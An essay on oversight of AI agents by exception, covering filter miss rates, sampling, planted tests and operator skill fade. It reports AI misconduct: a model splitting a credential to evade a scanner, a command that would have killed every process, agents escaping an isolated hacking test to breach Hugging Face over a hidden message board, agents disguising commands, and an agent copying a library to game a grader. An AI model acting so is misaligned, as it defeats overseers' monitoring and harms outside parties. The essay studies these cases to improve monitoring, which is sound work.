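People who read only flagged cases have to guess about everything else. Beer held that a manager who hears nothing may assume that work is normal. *Beer's ideas*, an online essay about his work, quotes an account of a cement-factory manager in Chile who discovered that a coal shortage might halt production. He travelled to the mine and solved the problem. Cybersyn's warning of a possible shortage arrived several days later, so the lack of a warning during those days did not show that work was normal.

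### Harmful actions that nobody flags

Even a fast filter misses some harmful actions. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions in a month, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the rest, so it flags about 590 actions, of which 90 (15%) are harmful. The other roughly 99,410 go through, including ten harmful ones.

Beer's assumption works well for any single action, because an action that has passed the filter has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 before filtering. It fails for the whole month, when ten harmful actions pass the filter and a manager who concludes that nothing went wrong has missed them all.

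Random checks are a slow way to find rare harmful actions. Suppose ten of 100,000 passed actions are harmful. If a reviewer reads a random fraction *f* of the 100,000, the chance of missing all ten is about (1 − *f*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 26%. The reviewer would have to read about 26,000 actions for a 95% chance of finding even one harmful action, which would take more than 430 hours at a minute each. Reading 500 gives only a 5% chance, and finding no harmful actions in that sample is still compatible with as many as 600 in the whole batch.

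The expected-cost rule would never send a person the actions that pass the filter. If a harmful action costs $2,000, the expected loss from each action that passes is 20 cents, while a review costs $20. It is still worth reading some of them to learn how much the filter misses, because the flagged cases don't include the misses.

Without that knowledge, a manager can't interpret a change in the number of flags. Suppose the monthly total falls from 590 to 545. The agents may have improved, or the filter may have deteriorated:

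| | First month | Better agents | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Share caught | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Total flags | 590 | 545 | 545 |
| Harmful actions among the flags | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 5 | 55 |

The reviewers' queue looks the same in both cases, including the share of flags that are correct, but the weaker filter misses eleven times as many harmful actions.

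Planted test cases can show whether the filter catches about 90% of failures or 45%, but only if there are enough of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 then contains about two defects, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects, one miss changes it by 2.5 points. Even with enough cases, the test measures detection only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

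Sampling weighted towards risky work can find failures that nobody planted. If eight of the ten missed actions were among 5,000 that touched live systems, a reviewer would need to read about 1,600 of those to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 26,000 from the whole batch. Anyone who uses such a sample to estimate the total must correct for the weighting. The method also relies on a guess about which work is risky, and the filter's designers may have made the same guess.

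It makes sense to plant cases regularly, spend most of the auditing time on risky work and keep a small random sample of everything else. Even then, auditors have to recognise a failure when they read it. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened, and that human reviewers often can't.

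### Harm spread over many steps or agents

Some harm is visible only across several actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so a person reading the whole session would have understood at once.

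OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the session as it develops. The monitor can stop the work and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine it was using. It did no damage because it timed out. The test used only failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it has the same limitation as planted cases.

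Reading whole sessions is still not enough when the harm is spread over many agents. Suppose a rule flags any agent with more than five failed logins in an hour. If 1,000 agents have three each, the rule flags none of them, despite 3,000 failed logins in total. This is the reverse of the problem Koehler warned about, where a summary can hide large departures in individual jobs. The remedy is to monitor what the agents share, such as servers, accounts and network connections, as well as the agents themselves.

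### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been using an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

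OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this beforehand. According to OpenAI's August technical report, around 26 May an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test and identified the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

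On 4 July the agents' combined activity knocked out a shared server, which led to a second alert the next day. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline and closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days before the second alert. Under Beer's design, the leaders would have heard about the June problem because it had continued.

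The intrusion seems to have raised no flag at OpenAI while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI dates its detection to 19 July, when a security tool reacted to separate activity on its systems. The following day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI discovered from that reply that its own agents were responsible.

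The filter missed the intrusion, but it had flagged related activity weeks earlier, and people let the work continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on them. The account of who knew what depends on what OpenAI has said, because METR's investigation did not cover how the company detected or handled the incident.

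One reason for the miss is that OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on staff use of coding agents, and monitored research tests like these less closely. It has since extended the monitoring, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging in hindsight, and in June an alert reached staff but the test continued.

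The change in what happens after an alert may therefore matter more. In June, the test continued unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

Reconstructing such an incident is difficult even when investigators know what to look for. METR's three-person team had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Audits of unflagged work need records like these that the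 agents cannot alter.

### When the standard is wrong

The agents' behaviour was partly due to a fault in the test. Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

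Flagging only departures from a plan cannot reveal that the plan is bad. Failure on a hard hacking task is a normal result, so no single failure would have revealed the problem. Taylor's manager, who received figures for every part of the business, would have had a better chance of noticing it. A table of attempts and successes for each task would have shown 198 tasks with no successes. Some of those might have been very hard rather than impossible, but someone could have checked before running them again.

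An open channel like Beer's dial might have revealed the problem earlier. In May, during training, an agent needed a file it could not reach and left a note on a shared server asking other agents to upload it. If agents had been able to report a faulty task to staff, a person might have received that message instead. But agents might also use the channel to avoid difficult work. Staff could allow for this by looking first at tasks that many agents had reported and none had solved.

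Unusually good results can also reveal a bad standard. In another training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent gained access to the original and copied it. The grader rewarded the exact match, and training reinforced the behaviour. A filter that flags only failures would have missed this result, but Taylor's advice to mark especially good results would have given a reviewer a reason to check it.

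### Losing the knowledge to judge an exception

Someone who reviews only exceptions may gradually lose the ability to judge them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and automation takes away that practice. But when they do have to take over, the situation is likely to be unusual and to require more skill than ordinary work.

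Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant may do well because they used to run it by hand. Their successors will not have that experience. The same could happen in software. An engineer who has written code for ten years can draw on that knowledge when an agent makes a mistake, but someone who has only ever handled agents' exceptions may not know what a sound solution looks like.

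Manheim and Homewood write that an overseer generally needs to understand a system's inputs and outputs, its components and their interactions, and how it responds to different kinds of change. Flagged cases are a poor way to learn this because few of them show the system working normally. The decision of 27 June shows how hard it can be to recognise abnormal activity. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so the on-call staff had to know what was normal for such a test before they could tell that this activity was not. OpenAI does not say why the staff decided as they did, so lack of knowledge is only one possible explanation.

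Experiments with simulated aircraft offer some evidence on how much involvement helps. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Twelve people operated one, two or four aircraft at a time while searching for targets. Some had a decision aid that was always right, and others had one that was right 95% of the time. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two. However, nobody supervised more than four aircraft, and the experiment did not follow operators over the months or years in which skills might fade. There seems to be no comparable study yet of people supervising AI agents.

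This does not mean that people should approve every action. When Anthropic's testers had to approve each action, they stopped fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. Bainbridge herself doubted that even a highly motivated person could keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

Bainbridge suggested that operators stay in practice by taking manual control for a short period in each shift, or by training on a simulator if that was impractical. A supervisor of coding agents could similarly do some tasks without them and read some sessions in full. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* gives another reason for regular involvement. If people detect errors late, the errors can accumulate before anyone takes over, so sustained supervision may be more valuable.

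The random sample of unflagged work can provide part of this practice. It is an inefficient way to find harmful actions, but it shows reviewers what agents ordinarily do. For this purpose, a reviewer would do better to read 50 complete sessions, including some that went well, than 5,000 isolated actions.
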